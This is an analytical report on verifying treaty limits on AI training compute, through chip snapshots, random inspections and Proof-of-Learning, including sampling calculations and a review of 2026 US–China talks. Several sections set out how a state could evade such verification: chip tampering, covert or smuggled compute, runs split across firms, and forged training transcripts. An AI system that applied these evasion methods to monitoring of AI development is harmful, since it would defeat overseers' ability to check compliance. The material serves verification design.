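# Enforcing rules on AI training when states may tamper with hardware or hide chips

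## What the rules would cover and how a state could break them

Verification of AI training means checking whether developers of the most powerful AI models follow agreed rules about how they build them. The rules may come from national law or a treaty, and may require anything from advance notice of a large project to a ban on projects above a certain size. Most proposals for checking compliance start from hardware, because the biggest models need large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can count, unlike copies of software. Much of the thinking comes from nuclear arms control. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, compares AI data centres to centrifuges, which can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. Training a useful programming assistant takes the same machines as training a tool for breaking into computers, and the two training runs differ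 at most in their code and data.

Unlike a company that breaks such a rule, a state that breaks a treaty has no government above it. The state may own the chips, and it can compel the people who run them and hide whole buildings. It is still an open question whether any monitoring regime could catch such a state, how much that would cost, and how much secrecy would have to be given up, though there are some good partial answers.

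### Training runs and how to count them

Current AI models are neural networks, which in practice are very long lists of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. The computer makes predictions from a batch of data, measures how wrong they are and adjusts the weights to do slightly better, repeating this thousands or millions of times. A training run is the whole computation that produces a new model or trains an existing one further. It is the most computation-intensive part of development (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*).

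Training a large model takes thousands of chips, partly because the model's weights do not fit in one chip's memory. Engineers split the weights across many chips, which then have to exchange results at every step. This requires very fast connections, which are one of the differences between a data-centre AI chip and the graphics card in a gaming computer. The other reason is that training on fewer chips would take longer than developers are willing to wait, and a calculation shows how much longer.

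The standard measure of a run's size is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in floating-point operations or FLOP. This is a quantity, like kilometres driven. The speed of a chip is FLOP per second. (Even specialists muddle the two: a law firm's summary of the European rules, WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), gives the total in operations "per second".) Shavit puts the speed of Nvidia's H100, the chip that most researchers use as a yardstick, at 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per day. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 of them for 90 days, and that they do useful work at 40% of top speed, an assumed but unremarkable figure, since chips spend a good deal of time waiting for data and for one another. Then:

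10,000 chips × 90 days × 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per day × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about three times the threshold in European law. At the same rate, a single H100 would need about 790 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and 790 of them would need one year. This should worry a verifier, because companies use thousands of chips to finish a model within months, but a violator willing to wait longer can use far fewer.

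### Rules a verifier could check

Shavit lists what an inspector could in principle learn about a training run: its total compute, properties of its training data, its settings (such as how much of the training used reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward), and the finished model's test scores. Which of these an inspector needs depends on the rule being enforced.

| Kind of rule | Example | What the verifier must learn |
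|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Declare every run above a set number of FLOP | That the run exists, and roughly how big it is |
| Compute limit | No run above a set number of FLOP | The size of every large run |
| Approval before training | A licence for any run likely to produce a dangerous model | The plan, and whether the run followed it |
| Limits on data or methods | No training on code that exploits software flaws | The data and settings themselves |
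| Required tests | Check for help with weapons of mass destruction before wide release | The finished weights, and proof that they came from the declared run |

Rules further down the table demand more of the prover's secrets. Rules can also combine several rows. Shavit gives the example of a rule that a model trained with more than a given amount of reinforcement learning on code may not exceed a given score on given tests. An article in War on the Rocks examines a more modest deal, in which the United States and China would have to declare any training run above a threshold in advance and let each other monitor it. Neither side would have to stop anything, and each would lose only the ability to surprise the other.

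A rule based on training compute is worth having only if compute tracks danger, and it does so only passably at best. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, still call it the best available proxy before a model is in use, since developers can estimate it in advance and outsiders can verify it without seeing trade secrets. They also list factors that weaken it. Better algorithms get the same abilities out of less compute. Developers now gain a good deal from work done after the main training phase and from letting a model compute for longer when it answers. Compute predicts average performance over many tasks but predicts performance on any single task poorly, and a rule may be aimed at a single task, such as designing a pathogen. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, concede that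 compute is an imperfect proxy. Even if a state proves that a run stayed below some number of operations, a separate analysis is needed to show that the number tracks danger.

The rule must also be checkable, which is a reason to base it on hardware. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and hard to see. Large clusters of AI chips are easier to monitor because they draw a lot of power and, as Sastry and colleagues point out, a handful of firms dominate several steps in making the chips. Governments tend to drop rules they cannot check. In early 1963, according to War on the Rocks, Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, but Washington wanted seven because seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

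Finally, the rule should leave ordinary computing alone. Shavit thinks policing people's own computers would be ethically unacceptable, and Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing altogether. This seems right, but it means the regime does not cover somebody who adapts an existing model on a few graphics cards or copies the weights of a prohibited one. Every regime of this kind therefore has a detection floor, the smallest prohibited run it can expect to catch.

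### The laws that count compute today

Three laws already use training compute to decide which models face extra duties. The European Union's AI Act is the most developed. Under the July 2026 text, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross this threshold, and must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. A much lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, and attach duties such as reporting safety incidents. Erben and colleagues propose raising the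 EU threshold to 10²⁶ as well, arguing that 10²⁵ now catches too many older models.

Nobody enforces any of the three by inspecting chips. The European Commission (2025) describes a "hardware-based approach" in its guidelines, in which providers estimate their own training compute from the chips they used. Providers can instead work from the model's architecture, and either way the estimate must fall within a 30% margin of error, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Erben and colleagues propose that a regulator ask for both estimates and treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of a breach. The Commission asks for far more precision than this check could confirm, and a provider who skewed both estimates in the same direction would pass. Erben and colleagues add that it is unclear whether the Act gives regulators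 the power to demand usage data from cloud companies.

### Washington and Beijing in early December 2026

Neither these laws nor any treaty lets anyone inspect a foreign government's data centres. The closest thing to a negotiation is the dialogue between the United States and China, but nothing public from it concerns limits on training.

In late September Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI). They also agreed to create a channel for warning each other of AI incidents, with a further exchange due by November, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump made clear at the time that cooperation had limits, saying that America was "leading by a lot" and that he was "not looking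 to open it up" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). VOA reported that by mid-November the channel was still not working and the two sides were relying on direct contact between senior officials.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The main result on AI emerged the next day, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks included this (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of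 military AI*). In the Chinese account, Xi called for coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Trump said that both leaders want regulations (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). A new American rule further restricting China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day they met. Analysts in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) expected the next meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in December, to focus heavily on appearances as well. Public reports don't make clear whether the separate AI session planned for November took place.

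At home, the Trump administration is relying on the companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that six of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have agreed to hire an external auditor for model safety by the end of 2026. Such auditors look at how models behave, so their work would not show Beijing how many chips are running or what they are used for.

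All this falls far short of letting a rival's inspectors into a data centre, and War on the Rocks suggests a reason why that may not change for some time. A shared warning system appeals to a state that fears falling behind, but much less to one that expects its lead to last. Trump came close to expressing the second view in September. A serious accident could change minds quickly, and Baker and colleagues point to the cooperation that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis. But governments could then use only methods that had already been built and tested.

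### The prover, the verifier and the owner who can open the chip

Shavit borrows the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer science. The prover owns the chips and must show that it follows the rules, and the verifier checks whether it does. He assumes that the prover is a "covert adversary", meaning that it will cheat if it benefits from doing so, but only if it expects to keep appearing compliant. This excludes a government willing to break the treaty openly. Under this assumption, the verifier only has to make detection likely enough to deter a careful government, even if cheating remains possible. A prover gains little by refusing inspection, because the parties can agree beforehand to treat refusal as a violation.

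When the prover is a company and the verifier is its own government, the verifier can fine and prosecute the company. Erben and colleagues suggest that it could also make cloud companies identify their large customers, keep a register of big computing clusters, check energy use and protect employees who report a breach. Each of these methods depends on someone the company does not control, such as a supplier, a court or an employee protected by law.

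When the prover is a state, the cloud company, the power utility and the courts all answer to it. An engineer who talks to foreign inspectors may be committing treason, so Baker and colleagues discuss how to shield whistleblowers from the state itself. Shavit adds that a government could order several firms to each lend a few chips to a shared training run, so that an inspector who audited any one firm would see very little of it.

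That leaves evidence from the chip itself, which verifiers usually get through attestation. An AI chip runs firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. In a typical design, the chip computes a short fingerprint of its firmware and signs it with a secret key that only this chip holds. A verifier with the matching public key can then confirm remotely that this particular chip is running approved firmware. Attestation depends on the root of trust, the part of the chip that guards the secret key. Anyone who extracts the key can sign any statement, and the verifier will not detect the forgery.

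Attestation works well against a thief on the internet but much less well against the chip's owner. Shavit reports a general view among hardware security researchers that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip, as a state that owns it would have, can defeat its attestation. He hopes that most such attacks damage the chip in ways that a later physical inspection would find. A state that also controls the chipmaker may not need to attack the chip, because the firm that writes and signs the firmware could leave a hidden way to switch the logging off. The leading American chips come from an American company, and China, according to Bessent, is trying to build out its own supply, so neither government has much reason to trust data from the other's chips.

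### Three ways to cheat

A state determined to train a prohibited model has roughly three ways to do it, which differ in the access they require and the traces they leave.

A state can give a false account of what its declared chips did, even if their logs are accurate. It might understate the size of a training run, leave out some of the training data or pass the run off as an exempt kind of work. Shavit admits that the last of these is hard to rule out, because AI chips also do climate modelling and other scientific work, and he knows of no straightforward way to tell such work from training. For now, some chips would therefore have to be exempt from logging. Misdescribing work requires no special access to hardware, but a mismatch between the state's account and another record, such as the logs, the power use or the model itself, can reveal it.

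A state can tamper with monitored chips so that their records are false. This takes either physical possession of the chips, skilled people and time, or help from the chipmaker. Tampering leaves physical marks on the chip and its packaging, or hidden flaws in the firmware or design. The hidden flaws are much harder to find.

A state can also use chips outside the tracking system, known as covert compute. Monitoring equipment may miss this even when it works perfectly, because the chips are in a different building. The state needs somewhere to run the chips and a way to get them, such as smuggling, old stock or its own factory. The evidence lies outside the computers, in purchases, construction, electricity use, heat and the people who know.

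Studies written for domestic regulators tend to skip the second route, tampering with the hardware. Erben and colleagues name two concerns for the EU, under-reported compute and undeclared models. Falsifying a chip's records gains nothing under a regime that never reads them, but tampering becomes worthwhile once the verifier relies on the hardware. A clever state would also combine routes, for example by running most of a job on hidden chips and passing off the rest as research.

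Shavit's 2023 scheme was the first full answer to all three. At random moments, the firmware on each AI chip saves a copy of the model weights held in the chip's memory, called a weight snapshot, and stores a fingerprint of it where the owner cannot alter it. The owner keeps a training transcript for every run (the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints) and must produce one that accounts for each snapshot. The verifier then tests whether that training would have produced those weights, ideally without seeing the data or the model itself. If the transcript passes, it shows whether the run followed the rules. To detect tampering, inspectors physically examine a random sample of chips, large enough that any big prohibited run would probably have used at least one of them. To address covert compute, the countries that make chips track each one from the factory onwards, so that the sample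 comes from a complete list. Shavit presents this as a high-level design with unsolved problems, including one that firmware cannot fix: hundreds of thousands of AI chips had already been sold by 2023, many without the security features the scheme needs, and governments may not be able to find them all.

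## How many chips must be inspected to catch a prohibited run

A large training run leaves traces on thousands of chips, and an inspector needs to find only one of those chips, so Shavit's scheme can work by inspecting a random sample of a state's AI chips. The sample size depends mostly on the share of the state's chips that the prohibited run would use. For very large runs, the number is manageable, provided that the chips' records are accurate or inspectors can detect tampering with them.

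### What an inspector finds on a chip

Each chip in a large run holds only a piece of the model's weights, called a shard, which is a list of millions or billions of numbers. The chips update their shards after every training step, so a chip taking part in a run always has recently updated weights in its memory. Shavit wants to capture them there.

At every tick of the chip's clock, the firmware has a tiny chance of interrupting the work. When it does, the chip pauses briefly and sends a copy of its shard of the weights to the ordinary processor beside it, which saves the copy in the owner's storage. The firmware also runs the shard through a hash function, a publicly agreed procedure that turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint. The verifier gets only the fingerprint. In practice, nobody can recover the weights from the fingerprint or find different data that produces the same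 one.

The firmware can store the fingerprint in on-chip memory that nothing else can write to, which suits a data centre with no outside connection. Otherwise, the chip can sign the fingerprint, send it to a server the verifier trusts, and wait for a receipt before resuming work. Snapshots have to happen at random times because an owner who knew when the next one was due could swap in harmless weights just before it.

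When an inspector later reads the fingerprint, the owner must produce the matching shard and the training transcript. The inspector can't tell from the shard alone how big the run was, so the owner needs a transcript for every sampled chip, including chips that did small, legal jobs.

An owner could avoid all this by installing firmware that doesn't log. Shavit proposes that chips run only firmware signed by the chipmaker, and that chipmakers sign only versions that log. Nvidia has used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards. Chips would also have to block downgrades to older versions that don't log. An owner might put off the update until just before an inspection, so the chip may need to confirm remotely, well in advance, that it has the new version.

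Finding the weights is also awkward because different programs keep them in different parts of the memory. The firmware could record the program and the memory regions that supposedly hold the weights, and analysts could check afterwards whether those regions did hold them. A more intrusive method is for the verifier to approve each program before the chip will run it.

In the physical inspection, the inspector first checks the serial number to confirm that this is the chip the verifier picked and that the owner hasn't secretly sold it. The inspector then reads the log and looks for signs of tampering. The inspection can take place in the data centre or at a neutral site, since AI chips usually sit in servers that are easy to remove, and the owner can take out the storage first. A state that doesn't want foreigners in its buildings would probably prefer to ship the servers.

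Snapshots can slow a run, because the other chips may have to wait for the frozen one. Shavit's worked examples use a rate of one snapshot per chip every ten days. At that rate, a run on 38,600 chips, enough for 10²⁶ FLOP in a month at full speed, would be interrupted about every 22 seconds. If each interruption lasted one second and every chip waited, the run would lose about 4.5% of its time. Shavit thinks owners would accept a total overhead of 1% far more easily than one of 20%, so the length of each freeze matters a lot.

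### Chips that do other work

The scheme exempts climate modelling and other scientific work because these jobs have no weights to snapshot, but this leaves a large gap. Shavit would also like to exempt chips used in teaching and small-scale research, where the paperwork would be prohibitive. The verifier can then be confident only about the chips the prover has agreed to have monitored. Shavit suggests that verifiers use their leverage to bring more chips under monitoring over time.

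Even a small exemption could allow a prohibited run. The 38,600 chips in the example are about 0.2% of the world's stock, so exempting one chip in 500 would leave enough chips to do a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in a month, if one state held all the exempt chips and could connect them.

Shavit suggests some ways to close the gap. The software that prepares non-training programs for the chip could sign them, so that the firmware recognises them. Or every chip, whatever it is doing, could occasionally record its memory and program, and the verifier could work out later which records came from training. The easiest case is a chip running a finished model for users, because it has weights in memory that the firmware can record in the same way. For teaching and research chips, he suggests restricting the connections between them so that they are useless for a large run. The verifier would need to confirm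 afterwards how the chips had been connected, a problem Shavit leaves open.

### From one chip to a sample

A short probability calculation gives the sample size. In a simple case, the prohibited run lasts exactly as long as the interval between inspection rounds.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| H | Size of the run the verifier wants to catch, in FLOP | 10²⁶ |
| a | FLOP that one chip can do in a day | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ (an H100) |
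| T | Length of the run and of the monitoring period, in days | 30 |
| C | Number of chips on the verifier's list | 20 million |
| f | Average number of snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| p | Chance of catching the run | 0.9 |
| s | Chips to inspect in each period | To be found |

One chip can do aT operations in the period, so the run needs at least H/(aT) chips, which is about 38,600 here. That is H/(aTC) of the chips on the list, or roughly one in 520.

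Inspecting one of these chips may still find no evidence, because the chip may not have taken a snapshot during the run. Snapshots come at random, on average fT = 3 per chip over the month, so by the Poisson distribution the chance that a chip has none is e^(−fT), about 5%. Each draw therefore finds evidence with probability (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−fT)), about one in 546.

If one draw finds evidence with that probability, s draws all miss with probability (1 − (H/(aTC))(1 − e^(−fT)))^s. The verifier wants this to be no more than 1 − p, or 10%. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

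s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/(aTC))(1 − e^(−fT)))

For the values in the table, s is 1,255 chips every 30 days worldwide, or about 42 a day and 15,000 a year.

The required sample doubles if the list has twice as many chips, if the run is half the size, or if the verifier wants a 99% chance of detection instead of 90%. A state that cheats only when it expects to get away with it might be deterred by a much lower chance of detection, and a 50% chance would take only about 4,600 inspections a year. More frequent snapshots would hardly reduce the sample, because 95% of the chips in the run already have one. Taking snapshots one-fifth as often would cut the time lost to freezing from 4.5% to about 0.9%, but the verifier would need about 32,000 inspections.

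A snapshot from a run's first H operations doesn't prove a violation, because the owner could have stopped at that threshold and stayed within the rules. Shavit therefore promises the full detection probability only for runs of at least 2H, in which a snapshot from the second half is incriminating. This method can't give a 90% chance of catching every run that exceeds or nearly exceeds a treaty limit of 10²⁶ operations. To reach 90% for runs somewhat over the limit, the verifier has to set H at a fraction of the limit and ask about large runs before they finish. With H at half the limit, this takes about 31,000 inspections. Shavit is not very concerned about small overshoots, since a model's performance improves slowly with extra compute and a violation of less than a factor of two may not matter much.

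### The bill in 2023 and today

In 2023 Shavit calculated that a verifier would have to inspect 771 chips a year from an owner of 100,000 H100s to have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP. The number fell to 60 for a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP and rose to 24,300, almost a quarter of the owner's chips, for a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. For the 10²⁵ FLOP run, he seems to have used a shortcut that is accurate when the run occupies a small share of the chips. The exact formula gives about 758.

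He also estimated the staff needed for a worldwide regime after several more years of growth, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere on earth would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year, or 232 inspectors if each can inspect 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

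The world now has roughly the stock he imagined. The research group Epoch AI estimates cumulative chip sales from company accounts and press reports, and converts them to H100-equivalents by comparing how many 8-bit operations each chip can do. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, the global stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it grew from about 12 million H100-equivalents in the middle of that year to roughly 20 million by the end. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) finds that total computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, and a Russian press report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), dates this growth to the year up to the second quarter of 2026. Multiplying 12 million by 2.6 gives about 31 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026.

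The figures below are not Shavit's. They come from putting the newer stock into his formula, with everything else as in the example.

| Size of run | Chips needed for 30 days | Inspections a year, 20 million H100-equivalents (end of 2025) | Inspections a year, 31 million (mid-2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,900 | 153,000 | 237,000 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 38,600 | 15,000 | 24,000 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 386,000 | 1,500 | 2,400 |

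At 1,000 chips per inspector, a regime to catch training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP would need 24 inspectors today, and one to catch runs of 10²⁵ FLOP would need 237, close to Shavit's original number.

These numbers are approximate. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* gives most of its estimates an uncertainty of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and it doesn't deduct chips that owners have retired. Some of the chips sold had also not yet been installed, but a verifier would have to keep those on its list because it can't know they are idle without inspecting them.

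The number of inspections also depends on the speed of the chips. Shavit's figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second is for 16-bit arithmetic. The H100 can do nearly twice as many 8-bit operations, 1.979 × 10¹⁵ per second according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and major labs now widely train with 8-bit numbers. A violator who used them throughout would need about half as many chips, and the verifier would need about twice as many inspections. But Shavit also assumes that chips always run at full speed. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, the violator would need two and a half times as many chips and the verifier would need 6,100 inspections instead of 15,000, which nearly cancels out the correction for 8-bit training.

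The chips' total computing power matters more than their number. The two figures were about the same at the end of 2025, since Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* also puts the number of chips shipped at roughly 20 million. As newer chips get faster, a violator needs fewer of them, and a random draw is less likely to pick one of them. The verifier can partly offset this by drawing fast chips more often than slow ones.

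The figure of 1,000 chips a year per inspector is probably the weakest in the estimate. It works out at about four per working day, and Shavit had no trial inspections to base it on. He recommends that companies practise inspections, partly to get better cost estimates. If a proper search for tampering took a week per chip, an inspector might manage 50 a year, and the end-2025 stock would require about 300 inspectors for 10²⁶ FLOP and 3,000 for 10²⁵. Inspectors would also have to travel between sites, because the chips in one run tend to sit together and the verifier learns much less from inspecting 100 chips in a single building than from inspecting 100 drawn from the whole list. Shipping servers to a central site would reduce this travel.

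For a treaty between two countries, the verifier can sample each country's chips separately. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has 2.7 million H100-equivalents based on supply and 2.8 million based on demand, but warns that both figures could be wrong. Using the lower figure, the verifier would need about 2,000 inspections a year in China to catch a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and about 21,000 to catch one of 10²⁵. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, so equal protection for both sides would require roughly seven inspections in the United States for every one in China. Washington may find that hard to accept, even though the difference comes only from the United States having more chips.

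The number of inspections needed also rises as the stock of chips grows. If the stock kept growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, catching a 10²⁶ run would take about 62,000 inspections by mid-2027, up from 24,000. Shavit expects the largest runs to stay easy to catch because they grow too, but that helps only if the threshold rises with them, and better algorithms create pressure to lower it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that monitoring each chip individually can still work at a lower threshold, at a higher cost.

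### Using fewer chips, more chips or other people's chips

Training the same model on far fewer chips for longer barely helps a violator evade random sampling of monitored chips. Suppose the violator in the example uses 386 chips for 3,000 days instead of 38,600 chips for 30 days. Each sampled chip is then 100 times less likely to be one of the violator's, but the verifier draws 100 monthly samples before the run ends instead of one. The chance of detection stays at almost exactly 90%.

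Shavit tested this for runs up to 100 times longer. If the original run would have used a share b of the prover's chips, and the violator stretches it by a factor of k, the verifier's chance of catching it is 1 − (1 − b/k)^(ks). This chance falls slightly as k grows, and it falls most when the original run would have used a large share of the chips. At a 20% share, it drops from 90% to about 87%, and the reduction was less than 5% in every case he tried. He assumes that nearly every sampled chip has a snapshot, which is easier to satisfy in longer runs. Stretching a one-month run by a factor of 100 would also delay the finished model by about eight years.

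The violator could instead use many more chips for a shorter time, hoping that most will stop before they take a snapshot. Shavit proves that this can only raise the chance of detection. The size of the run fixes the total chip time and therefore the expected number of snapshots, which is about 116,000 in the example. A second snapshot on the same chip doesn't help the verifier, and spreading the work over more chips makes such repeats rarer. If the violator uses 77,200 chips for 15 days, only 78% of them will have a snapshot, but that is still about 60,000 incriminating chips, compared with 36,700 before. The same 1,255 inspections would then catch the run with a probability of about 98%.

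Cooperation between several owners, which a government could order, is more dangerous. A verifier might audit only one of ten companies that each own a million H100s. Catching a run of 10²⁶ FLOP inside the audited company with 90% probability would take 62 inspections a month. If the run were split evenly among all ten companies, the same 62 inspections would catch it only about 20% of the time.

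Shavit's remedy is to treat all the owners as one and sample from everybody's chips. As he warns, this takes many more inspections than auditing a single company, but the rate per chip hardly changes. In the example, 62 inspections at each of the ten companies bring the chance of detection back to about 90%. It would be a mistake to exempt companies because they are too small to carry out a prohibited run alone. Concentrated ownership helps. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, though that still leaves nearly 6 million H100-equivalents with everyone else. When the owners are in different countries, sampling them together requires a treaty that covers all of those countries. ChinaTalk's figure for China includes an estimate of computing power rented from Western cloud companies, which an inspector confined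 to Chinese territory could not inspect.

### When the record is false or the chip isn't on the list

All these calculations assume that inspecting a sampled chip from the prohibited run will reveal the violation. A state that expects inspections may tamper with every chip it uses so that the logs contain no evidence of the run. The inspector then has to detect the tampering, which Shavit's formula in effect treats as certain.

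It is easy to relax this assumption. Let q be the probability that an inspector who examines a tampered chip notices. Snapshots no longer matter, so each draw succeeds with probability q × H/(aTC), and the sample becomes

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − qH/(aTC))

When a run uses a small share of the chips, the number of inspections needed, s, is roughly proportional to 1/q, where q is the chance that inspecting a tampered chip reveals the tampering. To catch a run of 10²⁶ FLOP among 20 million H100-equivalents, inspectors who spot every tampered chip would need about 14,500 inspections a year. Those who spot half would need 29,000, and those who spot one in ten would need 145,000. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, inspectors who spot one in ten would need about 1.45 million. A verifier with a fixed budget can therefore choose between inspecting more chips and inspecting each one more thoroughly, and a method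 that is twice as likely to detect tampering is worth paying up to twice as much for per inspection.

This estimate is still too optimistic because it treats each inspection as independent. A state would probably tamper with all its chips in the same way, so if the inspectors' equipment can't detect that kind of tampering, they will miss it on every chip. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the state has found such a method. The overall probability of detection then can't exceed 70%, however many chips the inspectors examine, so how detectable the tampering is matters more than the sample size. Inspectors can address this by using several different kinds of examination and keeping the state from predicting which ones a given chip will get.

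Inspectors who sample from a chip registry cannot catch a run that uses only unregistered chips, even if they examine every chip on the registry. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. At full speed, 290,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of about 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a month.

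## Checking that a declared training run is the one that took place

When an owner produces a shard of weights that matches a chip's logged fingerprint, the match proves only that the shard was in the chip's memory when the fingerprint was taken. The verifier has to rely on the owner's training transcript for everything else about the run, and so needs a way to tell a true transcript from a forged one. Nobody has yet built a method that is both provably secure and efficient enough for a large run, though several partial methods could make forgery risky.

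### Why the verifier can't just repeat the run

The settings in a transcript include the training code and the random seed. These settings and the data, in the order the model saw it, almost fully determine the weights at every point in the run. A shard holds at least a million numbers, so even if each number could take only two values, there would be at least 2^1,000,000 possible shards. A false transcript will therefore practically never lead to the logged shard by accident. Shavit thinks it plausible that a state would also struggle to construct a false transcript that leads to the logged shard, but he has no proof.

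A verifier could check a declared run by repeating it and comparing the results. For the 10²⁶ FLOP run in the earlier example, this would take another 38,600 H100s for a month. The verifier would also need the owner's data, code and weights, which the owner is unlikely to hand over.

Repeating a declared training run wouldn't reproduce its results exactly, even if the declaration were honest. A chip rounds the result of every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on how the chip happens to schedule its work. Each training step starts from the weights left by the one before, so two honest repetitions gradually drift apart. A state could also make a claim that repetition can't test, for instance that a snapshot of the model's weights was taken before any training, when the weights were still random.

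### Proof-of-Learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) addresses two problems other than rule enforcement. A company whose model has been stolen may want to prove that it trained the model, and a developer who outsources training to other people's computers may want to know that they did the work. In both cases, the trainer saves a checkpoint, a complete copy of the weights, every k steps and records which data it used in between. The verifier checks that the starting weights look random, then re-runs only some of the segments between neighbouring checkpoints.

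To re-run a segment, the verifier loads the checkpoint at its start, Wᵢ, and trains for k steps on the recorded data. This gives a new set of weights, W′ᵢ₊ₖ, which should be close to the trainer's next checkpoint, Wᵢ₊ₖ. The verifier accepts the segment if

‖Wᵢ₊ₖ − W′ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < ε

The double bars stand for the distance between the two lists of weights, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The tolerance, ε, must be large enough to allow for k steps of rounding noise and small enough to expose a segment that used different data. Short segments help because less noise builds up. Jia and colleagues found in experiments that honest proofs still passed when the hardware and software varied.

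Shavit's scheme also checks that the re-run produces weights within ε of the logged shard. This check uses the shard itself because changing a single digit would completely change the fingerprint.

Jia and colleagues argued that, to forge a proof, a thief who has only the finished model would have to work backwards through gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting weights. Their analysis suggested that this takes at least as much computation as training, so they counted a forgery as a threat only if it took less computation than honest training.

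### Forged proofs and the attempts to repair the scheme

Within months, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, pointed out that this security claim was unproven and then forged a Proof-of-Learning. They made small changes to the training data until a training step on it moved the weights to where they wanted them, so they didn't have to run training backwards. In one version of the attack, the forger does a short stretch of real training and then uses altered data to reach the stolen model in a single step. Another version chooses the intermediate checkpoints to exploit the tolerance, which the verifier can't just remove because honest trainers need it.

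A year later, all seven inventors of Proof-of-Learning co-authored Fang, Jia and colleagues' *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). Shavit cites both papers as showing attacks that get past the original checks. Re-running segments of training can show that the recorded data leads from one checkpoint to the next, but on its own it can't show that the trainer used that data to produce the checkpoints.

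Baker and colleagues describe a later attempt to close this gap, in which Choi and colleagues (2023) restrict what a transcript may look like. The starting weights and the order of the data must be verifiably random, which defeats any attack that depends on carefully ordered data. Models tend to memorize the data they were trained on most recently, so the verifier can test whether each checkpoint has memorized the batches that supposedly came just before it. A sudden jump in the weights between checkpoints is another warning sign. In some of Choi and colleagues' experiments, the differences caused by hardware noise were small compared with the signs of cheating. Baker and colleagues warn that there have been few such experiments and that someone may still find a new attack.

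They also describe an attack in which a state submits a "training" program that just copies out finished weights the state has hidden in the data file. Re-running the program would reproduce the checkpoints perfectly. To prevent this, the verifier could require the code to come in the three standard parts of a training program: one that makes predictions and measures their error, one that works out how each weight contributed to the error, and one that updates the weights. The verifier would connect the parts itself, keep each from accessing anything it doesn't need, and replace the second with its own version to see if the result changes. Most of the remaining hiding places would then be in the first part, so people or a code-reading AI model could concentrate their search there.

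### When the cheat has the true transcript

A state that trained a prohibited model is in a much stronger position than a thief because it can start its forgery from the true transcript. It may also be willing to pay twice the cost of training to hide a violation, whereas Jia and colleagues did not consider forgeries that cost more than honest training. Shavit therefore defines a stricter standard, Proof-of-Training-Transcript.

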